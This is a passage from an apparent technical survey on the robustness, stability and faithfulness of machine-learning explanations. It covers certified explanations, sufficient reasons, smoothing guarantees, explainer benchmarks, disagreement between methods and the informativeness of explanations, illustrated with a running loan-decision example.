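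The later *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) also guarantees a minimum overlap, but measures how far the distribution of the noisy explanation can shift before the overlap could drop too low. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) covers class activation maps, which are built from a network's last layers, and instead requires all of the top k pixels to stay in the top k. A wider gap between the scores at the cutoff gives a larger certified radius, as does letting pixels fall a few places below the cutoff. The researchers also ran attacks of increasing size, because the size of the smallest successful attack is an upper limit on any correct certified radius.

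*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the explanation as a segmentation of the image and certifies it pixel by pixel, so a viewer can see which parts of the map are guaranteed. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) explain classifiers that take a vote over many random subsets of the features. They reuse the votes to compute attributions, which saves computation, and claim the first provable protection against explanation-preserving attacks. Limiting how much an explanation can change doesn't protect against these attacks, because they mislead by keeping the explanation the same.

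These guarantees all concern the explanation's output, so an explainer that returned the same map for every image would have an infinite radius.

### Sufficient reasons within a radius

A sufficient reason is a guarantee about the model itself, and the usual definition covers every possible change to the free features, however extreme. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, limit the guarantee to a neighbourhood. A set S is sufficient within distance ε if

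for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x),

and a distance-restricted sufficient reason is such a set with no smaller one inside it. Contrastive explanations have a matching definition, and the hitting-set duality between the two still holds.

For the lender's applicant with a verified income (A), savings (B) and a guarantor (C), let the distance be the number of facts that change:

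| Facts that may change | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | the empty set |
| at most one | {A} | {A} |
| at most two | {A} and {B, C} | {A, B} and {A, C} |
| all three | {A} and {B, C} | {A, B} and {A, C} |

If only one fact may change, the applicant can lose her savings or her guarantor but not both, so a verified income is enough. This is the right explanation for someone worried that the lender recorded one fact incorrectly. If two facts may change, she could lose both, and her income alone is no longer enough. The radius determines both what an explanation contains and how many explanations there are. At a radius of two, {A, B} and {A, C} both hold against every allowed change, so proving that an explanation is robust doesn't show that it is the only one.

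Increasing the radius by one can greatly increase the number of sufficient reasons. In the unanimous vote with 21 features, changing any ten votes does not alter the result, so within a radius of ten the only sufficient reason is the empty set. Within a radius of eleven, there are 352,716 sufficient reasons.

Huang and Marques-Silva write that the number of sufficient reasons never decreases as the radius grows, but one of their own examples contradicts this. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose two scores add up to more than 1, and an applicant has 1 on both. If each score may fall by up to 0.5, the lender rejects her only if both fall, so holding either score fixed guarantees approval and she has two sufficient reasons. If each may fall by up to 1, a drop in either score alone can get her rejected, so only both scores together are sufficient and she has one sufficient reason. Any set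 that is sufficient within a large radius is also sufficient within a smaller one, because the smaller radius allows fewer changes, though the set may no longer be minimal.

The restriction links explanations to work on the robustness of predictions. In that field, an adversarial example is an input within distance ε of x that gets a different label, whereas the attacks on explanations kept the label. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) points out that a set of k features that can change the prediction corresponds to an adversarial example with k changed features. A set of features is therefore sufficient within ε exactly when fixing those features leaves no adversarial example in the neighbourhood.

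The deletion procedure can therefore replace the logic solver with a robustness tool, which engineers built for a different purpose. The tool checks whether freeing the next feature allows an adversarial example within ε. These tools have improved a lot, partly through a yearly competition. Huang and Marques-Silva report that, without the distance limit, logic solvers could explain only networks with a few tens of ReLUs.

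The tool has to be exhaustive. If it is an attack that sometimes fails, the program may free a feature that matters, and the resulting reason is not guaranteed to be sufficient. When an exhaustive tool runs out of time, the program can keep the feature, so the reason is still sufficient but possibly longer than necessary.

Asking about one feature at a time is slow when an image has thousands of pixels. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) speeds up the search for contrastive explanations by freeing features in batches. The method halves the batch repeatedly until it finds a feature without which the prediction can't change, keeps that feature, and starts again on the features before it. Finding a contrastive explanation with five of an image's 784 pixels takes about 60 questions instead of 784. Several computers can also share the questions.

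Izza and Marques-Silva note that if the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example, no contrastive explanation exists and the empty set is the only sufficient reason. In their earlier paper, a small classifier with two features labels the input (0, 1) as 0. The label can't change until the first feature reaches about 0.695, so the sufficient reason is the empty set for any radius below that and the first feature from that radius up.

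An empty sufficient reason means that every input in the neighbourhood gets the same label. That is a strong guarantee about the prediction, but it is useless as an answer to "Why did I get the loan?" The more robust a model's predictions are, the larger the radius has to be before its sufficient reasons contain any features. A lender that wants to give reasons therefore has to choose a radius large enough to include inputs that get a different label.

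No radius makes the reason empty for every applicant. A classifier with continuous inputs and more than one label has a decision boundary, and for any radius, some inputs are close enough to that boundary to have adversarial examples within that radius. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are bound to fail. Their argument rules out a guarantee for every input, but not a guarantee for one applicant, which is all a local explanation needs.

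### Adding features back

Verifying every allowed value of every free feature is still hard for large networks. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) prove a weaker claim that can be proved for larger networks. Their explanation is a selection of features, such as the quarter of an image's patches with the highest SHAP scores, with all other features set to zero. They call the selection stable if restoring any of the hidden features leaves the prediction unchanged. In one example, the model classifies the selected patches of a photograph as "goldfish", but adding one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl".

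A feature here is either hidden or has its original value, so the guarantee doesn't cover a patch that someone has brightened or replaced. There are still too many cases to check one by one. With 16 of 64 patches selected, the other 48 can be restored in 281 trillion combinations. Xue and colleagues therefore look at two limited versions:

- Incremental stability with radius r: adding up to r hidden features to the selection doesn't change the prediction.
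- Decremental stability with radius r: removing up to r unselected features from the full input doesn't change the prediction.

Decremental stability resembles a sufficient reason within a radius, because both start from the full input. With "verified income" as the selection, the lender's applicant keeps her loan if she loses either savings or a guarantor. But Xue and colleagues also require the selection to give the original prediction on its own, and an applicant with only a verified income is rejected. "Income and savings" meets both requirements. So does the selection of all three facts, which is stable because there is nothing left to add.

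To prove stability, Xue and colleagues replace the model with a smoothed one. Multiplicative smoothing (MuS) keeps each feature with probability λ, hides the rest, runs the original model and averages its class probabilities over many such random masks. An added feature can affect the result only when the mask keeps it, which happens with probability λ, and a class probability can't change by more than 1. Each added feature therefore moves the average by at most λ. The leading class can lose rλ while the runner-up gains rλ, so the label is safe for

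r ≤ (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes. For incremental stability they come from the selected features, and for decremental stability from the full input. Ordinary Gaussian noise on the mask wouldn't do, because it can make hidden features partly visible again.

Since p₁ − p₂ is at most 1, the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). With λ = ½, the largest provable radius is one feature. With λ = ⅛, the limit is four of 64 patches, and a lead of p₁ − p₂ = 0.6 guarantees a radius of only two. Smaller values of λ raise the limit but hide more of the image. At λ = ⅛, the original model receives an average of eight patches from a full image and only two from a 16-patch selection. This explains why the decremental radii in the experiments were larger than the incremental ones.

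Accuracy fell as λ decreased, more sharply for ResNet-50 than for the image and text transformers. The proven radii appear to be much smaller than the true ones. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions or removals that would change the prediction, the explanations often withstood changes to as much as half of the input. The search may have missed some combinations that would change the prediction, so the true radius lies between the proven one and the one the search suggested.

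In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach because its guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original. They instead measure the stability rate, the share of all ways to add at most r features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by testing random additions, which works for any model. Getting within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ takes log(2/δ)/(2ε²) trials, regardless of the number of features. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 150 trials. The method sets no upper limit on the radius r and does not reduce the model's accuracy.

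Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, meaning that no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. If 299 random additions all leave it unchanged, they can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of additions would change it. This is much weaker than hard stability, because with 48 hidden patches and r = 4, about 2,130 of the 213,053 possible additions could still change the prediction. Suppose a single patch always turns "goldfish" into "axolotl". The selection then isn't hard-stable even for r = 1, and an attacker could change the prediction by adding that patch. Its stability rate at r = 4 can still be 92%, because most random additions leave that patch out.

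Jin and colleagues still see a use for a small amount of smoothing, because it can raise the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Under a simplified definition of agreement between predictions, they prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between 100% and their lower bound on the rate by λ. With λ = 0.75, a lower bound of 80% would rise to 85%.

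## Evaluating explainers when several explanations are valid

Researchers often test an explainer by comparing its output with a stored reference explanation. Suppose a benchmark includes the lender's applicant with a verified income (A), savings (B) and a guarantor (C), and stores {A, B} as the reason for her approval. An explainer that returns {A, C} is equally correct, but it gets a lower score than two answers that are not sufficient reasons at all:

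| Explainer's answer | Is it a sufficient reason? | Jaccard overlap with {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | Yes | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | No, because one fact is redundant | 2/3 |
| {A} | No, because income alone doesn't guarantee approval | 1/2 |
| {A, C} | Yes | 1/3 |

In the unanimous vote with 21 features, an explainer that picked one of the 352,716 sufficient reasons at random would always give a valid explanation, but its average overlap with the stored reason would be about 0.36.

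A benchmark could instead store every valid answer and score each output against the closest one. This works for the lender, but not for the median loan decision in Audemard and colleagues' tests, which had about 459 trillion sufficient reasons.

### When a reference exists

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reference for evaluating explainers: the features that determine the true label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. An explainer describes the model, so the first kind can be wrong even when the researchers generated the data themselves.

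*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for attribution methods, gives an example with four features. The true label depends only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model can be very accurate while using only C and D. An explainer that correctly reports C and D would fail a test whose reference answer is A and B. OpenXAI's synthetic data avoids this by making the features independent and dividing the inputs into well-separated clusters, each with its own list of influential features. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on such data will rely on the listed features.

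Even a linear model, whose coefficients are known exactly, has more than one valid reference for judging an explainer. OpenXAI uses the coefficients as the reference for logistic regression, but they measure only how much the score changes per unit of each feature. For example, the lender's score rises by 3 points for each £1,000 of savings and 2 points for each year in the same job. An applicant has £1,000 more in savings than average and six more years in her job. The coefficients are 3 for savings and 2 for years in the job, while her SHAP scores, compared with the average applicant, are 3 and 12, so the two sets of numbers rank the features in opposite orders even though both are exact.

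This probably explains much of SHAP's poor result in OpenXAI. On the HELOC credit dataset, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.291 with the coefficients. Gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, also scored 0.291. Integrated gradients scored a perfect 1. That method normally also multiplies, by the feature's distance from the baseline, so its score suggests that OpenXAI's version leaves this step out.

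Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object that using a linear model's coefficients as the reference rewards explainers for ignoring the individual case, because the coefficients are the same for every input. I don't think this is a fault when the question is about slopes, since a linear model's slopes don't vary between inputs. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that common scores compare only the order and signs of the features, so they can't distinguish a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 from one with 0.5 and 0.3.

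### What agreement between explainers can show

Agreement between several methods can be weak support for an explanation when there is no reference to check it against. Rawal and colleagues explain one diabetes prediction by a neural network in four ways. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all rank glucose among the most important features, while the plain gradient ranks a measure of family history first. The first three methods all compare the patient with other inputs, whereas the gradient measures slopes at a single point, so the majority for glucose may reflect what most of the methods measure.

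Methods can also share a mistake. If two explainers use a baseline that is unsuitable for 20% of applicants, it remains unsuitable for those applicants even when the explainers agree. Agreement is better evidence when the methods answer the same question but are likely to fail in different ways, as with an exact calculation and an independently written sampling program.

Disagreement between explainers is equally hard to interpret. In the diabetes example, body mass index counts against the diagnosis in SHAP and for it in LIME. A model in which a higher index always raises the risk could produce both signs, because SHAP gives the index a negative score when the patient's value is below the background average. Two programs that return {A, B} and {A, C} also disagree, although neither has made an error.

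### Checking what an explanation claims

A more direct test is to check whether the explanation is true of the model. The check depends on the kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | These facts guarantee the prediction, and none is redundant | Search for a counterexample, then search again with each fact freed in turn |
| Counterfactual | This changed input gets a different prediction | Run the model on it |
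| Nearest counterfactual | No closer input gets a different prediction | Search all closer inputs exhaustively |
| LIME | This simple model matches the original near x | Compare their outputs on new neighbours |
| Gradient | The output changes at these rates | Change each feature slightly and rerun the model |
| SHAP | These are the average changes for this background | Compare with an exact or much longer calculation |

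For {A, C}, only the savings can vary, so we can confirm that the set is sufficient by running the model twice. {A, B} passes in the same way, and {A} fails. For SHAP, checking that the scores add up to the right total isn't enough, since any other division of that total would also pass.

A test of an explanation has to measure what the explanation claims. Deletion tests, like Warnecke and colleagues', measure how far the model's score falls without the highest-ranked features. Suppose another lender approves anyone with savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Her savings are a sufficient reason for approval, but deleting them doesn't change the decision because she still has a guarantor. Deletion therefore tests whether her savings were necessary, not whether they were sufficient. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) describes the same problem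 in a picture where the highlighted region and everything outside it each lead to the correct prediction. Deletion gives the highlighted region a poor score even though it is one of several valid explanations.

A test can also share a weakness with the explainer. Rawal and colleagues recreated an attack by Slack and co-authors (2019). In this attack, a model discriminates by race or gender on realistic inputs but uses a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explainer reports the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models on three datasets and checked whether common tests would score the true explanation above the false one. A test that perturbs the most important features and measures the change in output failed for three of the ten models, and one that perturbs the least important features failed for seven.

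The paper's own test, AXE, uses only real inputs. For each person, it takes the explanation's top n features, finds the people in the dataset most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for that person. AXE scored the true explanation higher for all ten models. It also treats the lender's two valid explanations alike, because everyone with an income and savings gets the loan, and so does everyone with an income and a guarantor.

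However, AXE tests whether features predict the model's output, and a feature can predict the output even if the model doesn't use it. An exact copy of a protected characteristic would score as well as the characteristic itself. AXE also requires only that a majority of similar people have the same prediction. If each asset is an independent coin toss, three quarters of people with a verified income get the loan, so {A} alone would pass. The ten models were a favourable case because each relied on a single feature.

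### Stable explainers and faithful explainers

OpenXAI scores stability with the relative measures from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues' earlier paper. The benchmark covers eight datasets, with a logistic regression and a small neural network for each, and explains up to 1,000 test inputs per dataset. These are the results for logistic regression:

| Explainer | Instability relative to input (log scale, average over datasets) | Rank correlation with coefficients (HELOC) | Change in output when top features are perturbed (HELOC) |
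|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.95 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Gradient | 3.16 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Gradient × input | 3.37 | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| SmoothGrad | roughly 10 to 15 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | roughly 10 to 15 | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | roughly 10 to 15 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | roughly 10 to 15 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

Stability is a poor indicator of faithfulness here. SmoothGrad matched the coefficients perfectly, but its instability was in the same range as that of random scores, while gradient × input was fairly stable but matched the coefficients badly. The results in the last column don't support SHAP or gradient × input either, but that test isn't neutral, because small perturbations test slopes. Rawal and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of perturbation would give SHAP or LIME a perfect score.

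SmoothGrad's instability is surprising, because it was the most stable explainer in the earlier paper on the measures based on the model's behaviour. The random noise in SmoothGrad is a likely cause, because variation between runs can inflate any measure that divides by a small change in the input. Agarwal and colleagues state that their results apply to their chosen settings.

### A reversed ranking of chest X-ray models

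Models can also swap ranks when the attribution method changes. In their position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, then compared each network's heatmaps from epoch 8, when only the final layer had been trained, with those from epoch 19, after the whole network had been fine-tuned. They measured stability as the overlap between the regions highlighted at the two epochs.

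| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The top two networks swap places, while ResNet50V2 comes last both times. The experiment covers only three networks, two related attribution methods and 2,430 images from one dataset, and Elangovan and Ting report no repeated training runs. It also measures change during training, which is closer to retraining than to local robustness.

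The swap depends heavily on tuberculosis, which gets 53% of the weight in the averages to correct for unequal class sizes, although it accounts for only 141 of the 3,354 test images. If we drop tuberculosis and keep the relative weights of the other four classes, DenseNet201 leads under both methods, by 0.79 to 0.78 under LayerCAM. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3 leads under LayerCAM by only 0.019, which the paper's appendix classifies as negligible. An explanation still depends on both the model and the method, but this experiment is weak evidence that rankings often reverse.

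Rankings of explainers also vary between studies. Warnecke and colleagues found LIME more repeatable than SHAP on all four of their security networks. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) found SHAP more repeatable on four ordinary tabular datasets, and SHAP's output hardly varied on two of them. The two studies used very different numbers of features and samples, so a claim that SHAP is more stable than LIME means little unless it states those settings.

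### Two proposals for measuring stability

Conti and colleagues ask how far down a ranking the order can be trusted. They run an explainer 50 times on the same input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores. The distance between two distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q),

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explainer is k-stable on an input if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features is at least a chosen distance apart, here 0.9. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, that requires average scores about 2.7σ apart.

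This measures repeatability without changing the input. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful explainer can get the highest score by always returning the same arbitrary, distinct numbers. A faithful explainer can score badly when the true scores are close together, but the low score is then a useful sign that the order is unreliable.

The definition also misses some ties. Compared with a person with no income, savings or guarantor, the lender's applicant has SHAP scores of 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for savings and the guarantor. If sampling puts savings second, the explainer can count as 2-stable because income and savings are clearly separated, even though savings and the guarantor are tied. Conti and colleagues' group version would detect this tie because it compares the chosen features with those left out.

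Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, cover more kinds of change. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) is

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanation after a small change. Separate versions of the index cover noise in the input, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and the passage of time.

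ERI leaves out the worst case by design. The gradient for the applicant with credit scores of 1.00 and 0.99 can flip completely within a radius of 0.008, but it changes by only 0.033 on average, so ERI would be 0.97. ERI also doesn't measure faithfulness, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. A constant explainer gets a perfect score of 1.

Some of the results also raise doubts about the measurements. On electricity data, random explanations drifted over time by an average of 0.0061 and integrated gradients by 0.9486, which gives them ERIs of 0.99 and 0.51 respectively. One reported drift is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. MCIR, a method the paper presents as especially reliable, has zero drift in every test by construction, so its perfect scores are not experimental findings.

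The redundancy test assumes that removing a duplicate feature should leave the remaining feature's score unchanged. Some methods, such as conditional SHAP, split credit equally between identical features. If two such features each get 1/4, removing one raises the other's score to 1/2. ERI counts this change as unreliability, although both explanations are correct for their own set of features.

### Testing in order

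These results support testing an explainer in four steps:

1. State the question and the reference point, including which output the explainer describes and the units of the features. Otherwise a correct SHAP score can fail a test designed for slopes.

2. Measure repeatability by rerunning the explainer on the same model and input. DFKI, a German AI research centre, notes in its catalogue of metrics that this matters only for explainers with a random component. Five runs may be too few, since they made the scores look better separated than they were on one of Conti and colleagues' four datasets. If the runs return different sufficient reasons or counterfactuals, check whether each one is valid before counting the variation as a fault.

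3. Measure local robustness within a stated radius while holding the prediction fixed, and compare the changes with the variation found in step 2. Say whether the result is an average, the worst change a search found or a proven limit.

4. Test faithfulness by checking the explanation's own claim. An explainer that fails here gains nothing from its stability.

Reporting each result separately for different groups of people also helps, because an overall average can hide differences between them. On the Adult income data, Agarwal and colleagues found noticeable gaps between men and women in the faithfulness of SHAP and gradient × input.

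### One score or several

A developer has to choose one explainer, and combining the results into a single number makes dozens of candidates easy to compare. Sengupta and colleagues offer an optional combined ERI for this reason. Elangovan and Ting want benchmarks to subtract a penalty when a model's stability varies between attribution methods, which would make it harder for researchers to publish only the favourable result.

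In a combined score, a good result on one property can make up for a bad result on another. In one of Sengupta and colleagues' tests, gradient × input had a temporal ERI of 0.21, and its top features gave a forecasting model an R² of 0.87 (where 1 is a perfect forecast). The constant explainer had an ERI of 1 and an R² of 0. In a weighted average of the two, the useless constant explainer scores higher once stability gets more than 52% of the weight.

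Elangovan and Ting's formula subtracts the variance between methods from the average stability, and its ranking of models also seems to depend on how images are weighted. They report 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3, which appear to count every image equally. Applied to the class-weighted averages in their main results, the same formula reverses the order, giving 0.69 for DenseNet201 and 0.71 for InceptionV3.

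No set of weights suits every user either. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list on which every item would change the outcome, with a scientist, who may accept some false leads in a long list rather than miss a discovery. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* adds that good results on the usual measures don't guarantee that an explanation is correct or useful.

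A better way to choose is to set a minimum for faithfulness and compare stability only among the explainers that meet it. Sengupta and colleagues similarly suggest pairing ERI with a requirement that the explanation be useful. Someone still has to choose the minimum, so evaluators should also publish the faithfulness and stability results separately. Readers who want a combined score can calculate it from these results, which they couldn't recover from the score alone.

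## What a recipient can infer from one explanation

A loan applicant usually gets one explanation and can't query the model, whereas an evaluator can rerun an explainer, search for counterexamples and compare several methods. Suppose a lender approves an applicant who has a guarantor, and tells her that the reason was her verified income and savings. If she knows that this is a sufficient reason, she can conclude that she would still get the loan without the guarantor. She can't conclude this if income and savings are only the two features with the highest SHAP scores.

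She also can't conclude that the guarantor doesn't matter, because "income and guarantor" is a sufficient reason too. From the same explanation, an auditor can't infer that the model doesn't use guarantors, and an engineer can't infer what the model would do if the savings data were missing.

### What data scientists do when explanations conflict

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied people who see more than one explanation. They held 30-minute interviews with 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists, so the results probably overstate how common it is for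 data scientists to use several methods.

Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead for differences in the top features, their order and the signs of their scores. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial that differed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. In the example below, the first explanation ranks income first, savings second and years in the job third, all with positive scores. The second ranks savings first, income second with a negative score, and years in the job third.

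| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share in common and in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share in common and with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share in common with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen features | 0.5 |
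| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 2/3 |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares LIME, SHAP, gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on tabular data, news texts and photographs. It increases the number of samples until the explanations stop changing much, and it calculates SHAP exactly on the COMPAS dataset, which has seven features. Sampling error therefore explains little of the disagreement between the methods.

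For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. We would expect this if gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes and the other two methods multiply slopes by distances. Feature agreement was higher, but it couldn't fall below 0.6 because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three.

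The methods disagreed more on the German Credit data, which has 20 features, and still more on the news texts, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP scored whole segments of each picture and had a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

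Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for each method to find the true explanation. But the methods also measure different quantities, and those quantities can differ more when the model is more complex.

In an online study, another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't measure how often methods disagree in practice, because the researchers picked the pairs to cover various levels of agreement. When asked which explanation they would rely on in a disagreement, participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0%.

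Of the reasons participants gave for their choice, 33% were that one method was better in general, for example because its theory was sounder or its paper more recent. Another 32% were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation chosen for matching someone's expectations can't correct those expectations.

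Participants could not query the network during the task, so they could not test either explanation. The researchers also asked how they handled disagreements between explanations at work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered such disagreements. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc heuristics or don't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

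*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control, during training, how much explainers disagree. Reducing disagreement may spare users some confusion, but if a developer has trained a model so that explainers agree, a recipient can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues ask what even a perfectly computed explanation reveals about a model. Let 𝓕 be the set of models that the recipient considers possible beforehand. Learning the prediction f(x) leaves

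𝓕_predict = all g in 𝓕 with g(x) = f(x).

Learning the explanation leaves 𝓕_explain, the members of 𝓕_predict for which the same explanation is valid. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model. It is informative if it also makes the remaining set less complex:

R_n(𝓕_explain) < R_n(𝓕_predict).

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, draw n random inputs, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best:

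R_n(𝓕) = E[ max over g in 𝓕 of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels scores 1, and a set with only one function scores 0. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since there may be no single best function.)

The lender's three yes/no facts define eight kinds of applicant, so there are 256 possible rules for approving or rejecting them. If the applicant also knows that having an extra asset never turns an approval into a rejection, only 20 of those rules are possible.

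| What the applicant knows | Rules left | Rules left if an extra asset never hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 256 | 20 |
| She is approved | 128 | 19 |
| "Income and savings" is a sufficient reason | 36 | 5 |
| Income is the only fact in every sufficient reason | 16 | 2 |
| "Income and savings" and "income and guarantor" are the only sufficient reasons | 8 | 1 |

In this small case every explanation helps, and prior knowledge about the model helps too. Günther and colleagues prove that this is not true of most popular explanations when the set of possible models is very large:

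| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slopes that change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual without a guarantee that it is nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

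The proof for gradients takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it in a tiny region around x so that its gradient at x matches the reported one. The region can be small enough to contain none of the random inputs, so the function fits the labels as well as before. Restricting the possible functions to those with the reported gradient therefore doesn't reduce how well the best of them fits random labels. The same argument works for models that are almost linear but have tiny, steep ripples, so a model that is simple overall can still have an uninformative gradient.

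SHAP can't be manipulated so locally, because it uses the model's output far from x. But the scores at x depend only on the average output and on inputs that share a feature value with x. If the features are continuous, a deep tree can fit any finite sample using leaves so small that they contain none of these inputs. This holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

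An anchor with 95% precision has a similar gap, since a deep tree can fit any labels on the random inputs and still give x's label to 95% of the region. An anchor with 100% precision and a region of positive probability has no such gap, and is informative even about trees of any depth. The nearest counterfactual is also informative because it guarantees that every closer input has x's label, though practical programs rarely give that guarantee. Both explanations narrow down the possible models because they describe a whole region. For yes/no facts, a sufficient reason is an anchor with 100% precision, but a sufficient reason that fixes someone's income at exactly £31,250 may cover hardly anyone else.

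A gradient becomes informative in the same way if someone vouches for it in a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as the explanation together with a radius r and a limit δ such that

‖E(f, y) − E(f, z)‖ ≤ δ‖y − z‖ for all y and z within r of x.

Such a gradient is provably informative about any differentiable function with bounded slopes, whereas a plain gradient is not informative about these functions.

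Suppose an applicant is 12 points short and her score currently rises by 3 points per £1,000 of savings. She can't tell from this rate alone how much her score would rise if she saved £4,000. But if the lender also guarantees that, for changes of up to £5,000, the rate changes by at most 0.1 for each £1,000, then a straight-line forecast over a change of t thousand pounds is wrong by at most 0.1t²/2 points. Saving £4,000 would add between 11.2 and 12.8 points, which might not be enough, but saving £4,400 would add at least 12.2.

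### What the theory implies for practice

Günther and colleagues conclude that a recipient can't deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations unless the developer vouches for a simple model or a stable explanation, but this is too strong to cover every practical case. The negative results assume that the recipient can rule out almost nothing in advance, whereas an auditor may know the type of model, its depth or the training method. An uninformative explanation can also be true and useful. For example, a valid counterfactual shows a loan applicant one input that the lender would approve, which may be what she asked for even though a single point has no effect on the Rademacher complexity.

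A recipient who follows a counterfactual explanation will rarely reach the exact point it describes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her that she needs $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will have the money at 34, but the counterfactual described someone aged 32. By relying on the advice, she assumes that it also holds for nearby inputs, and whether it does is the kind of information the theory requires.

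The positive results are also weaker than the word "informative" suggests. The definition requires only some reduction in complexity, however small. The proof that SHAP is informative about trees of depth at most 30 uses a sample of at least 2³⁰ inputs, or about a billion. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its results don't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, or establish how smooth a model has to be for its gradients to be useful.

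The paper also discusses the objection that a local explanation should account for one decision and not help anyone reconstruct the model. It answers that every practical method computes its explanation by probing the model at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily restricts how the model can behave there. It also argues that we can't judge an explainer by a single explanation. The first point is convincing for the lender's applicant, because she wants to know what happens if she loses her savings, which is a question about a different input.

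More explanations do not necessarily help. Günther and colleagues state that uninformative explanations remain uninformative no matter how many are combined. For gradients, this follows from their proof, because a function can bend near each of several points. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since two facts that are useless separately can be decisive together.

### The supplier's choice

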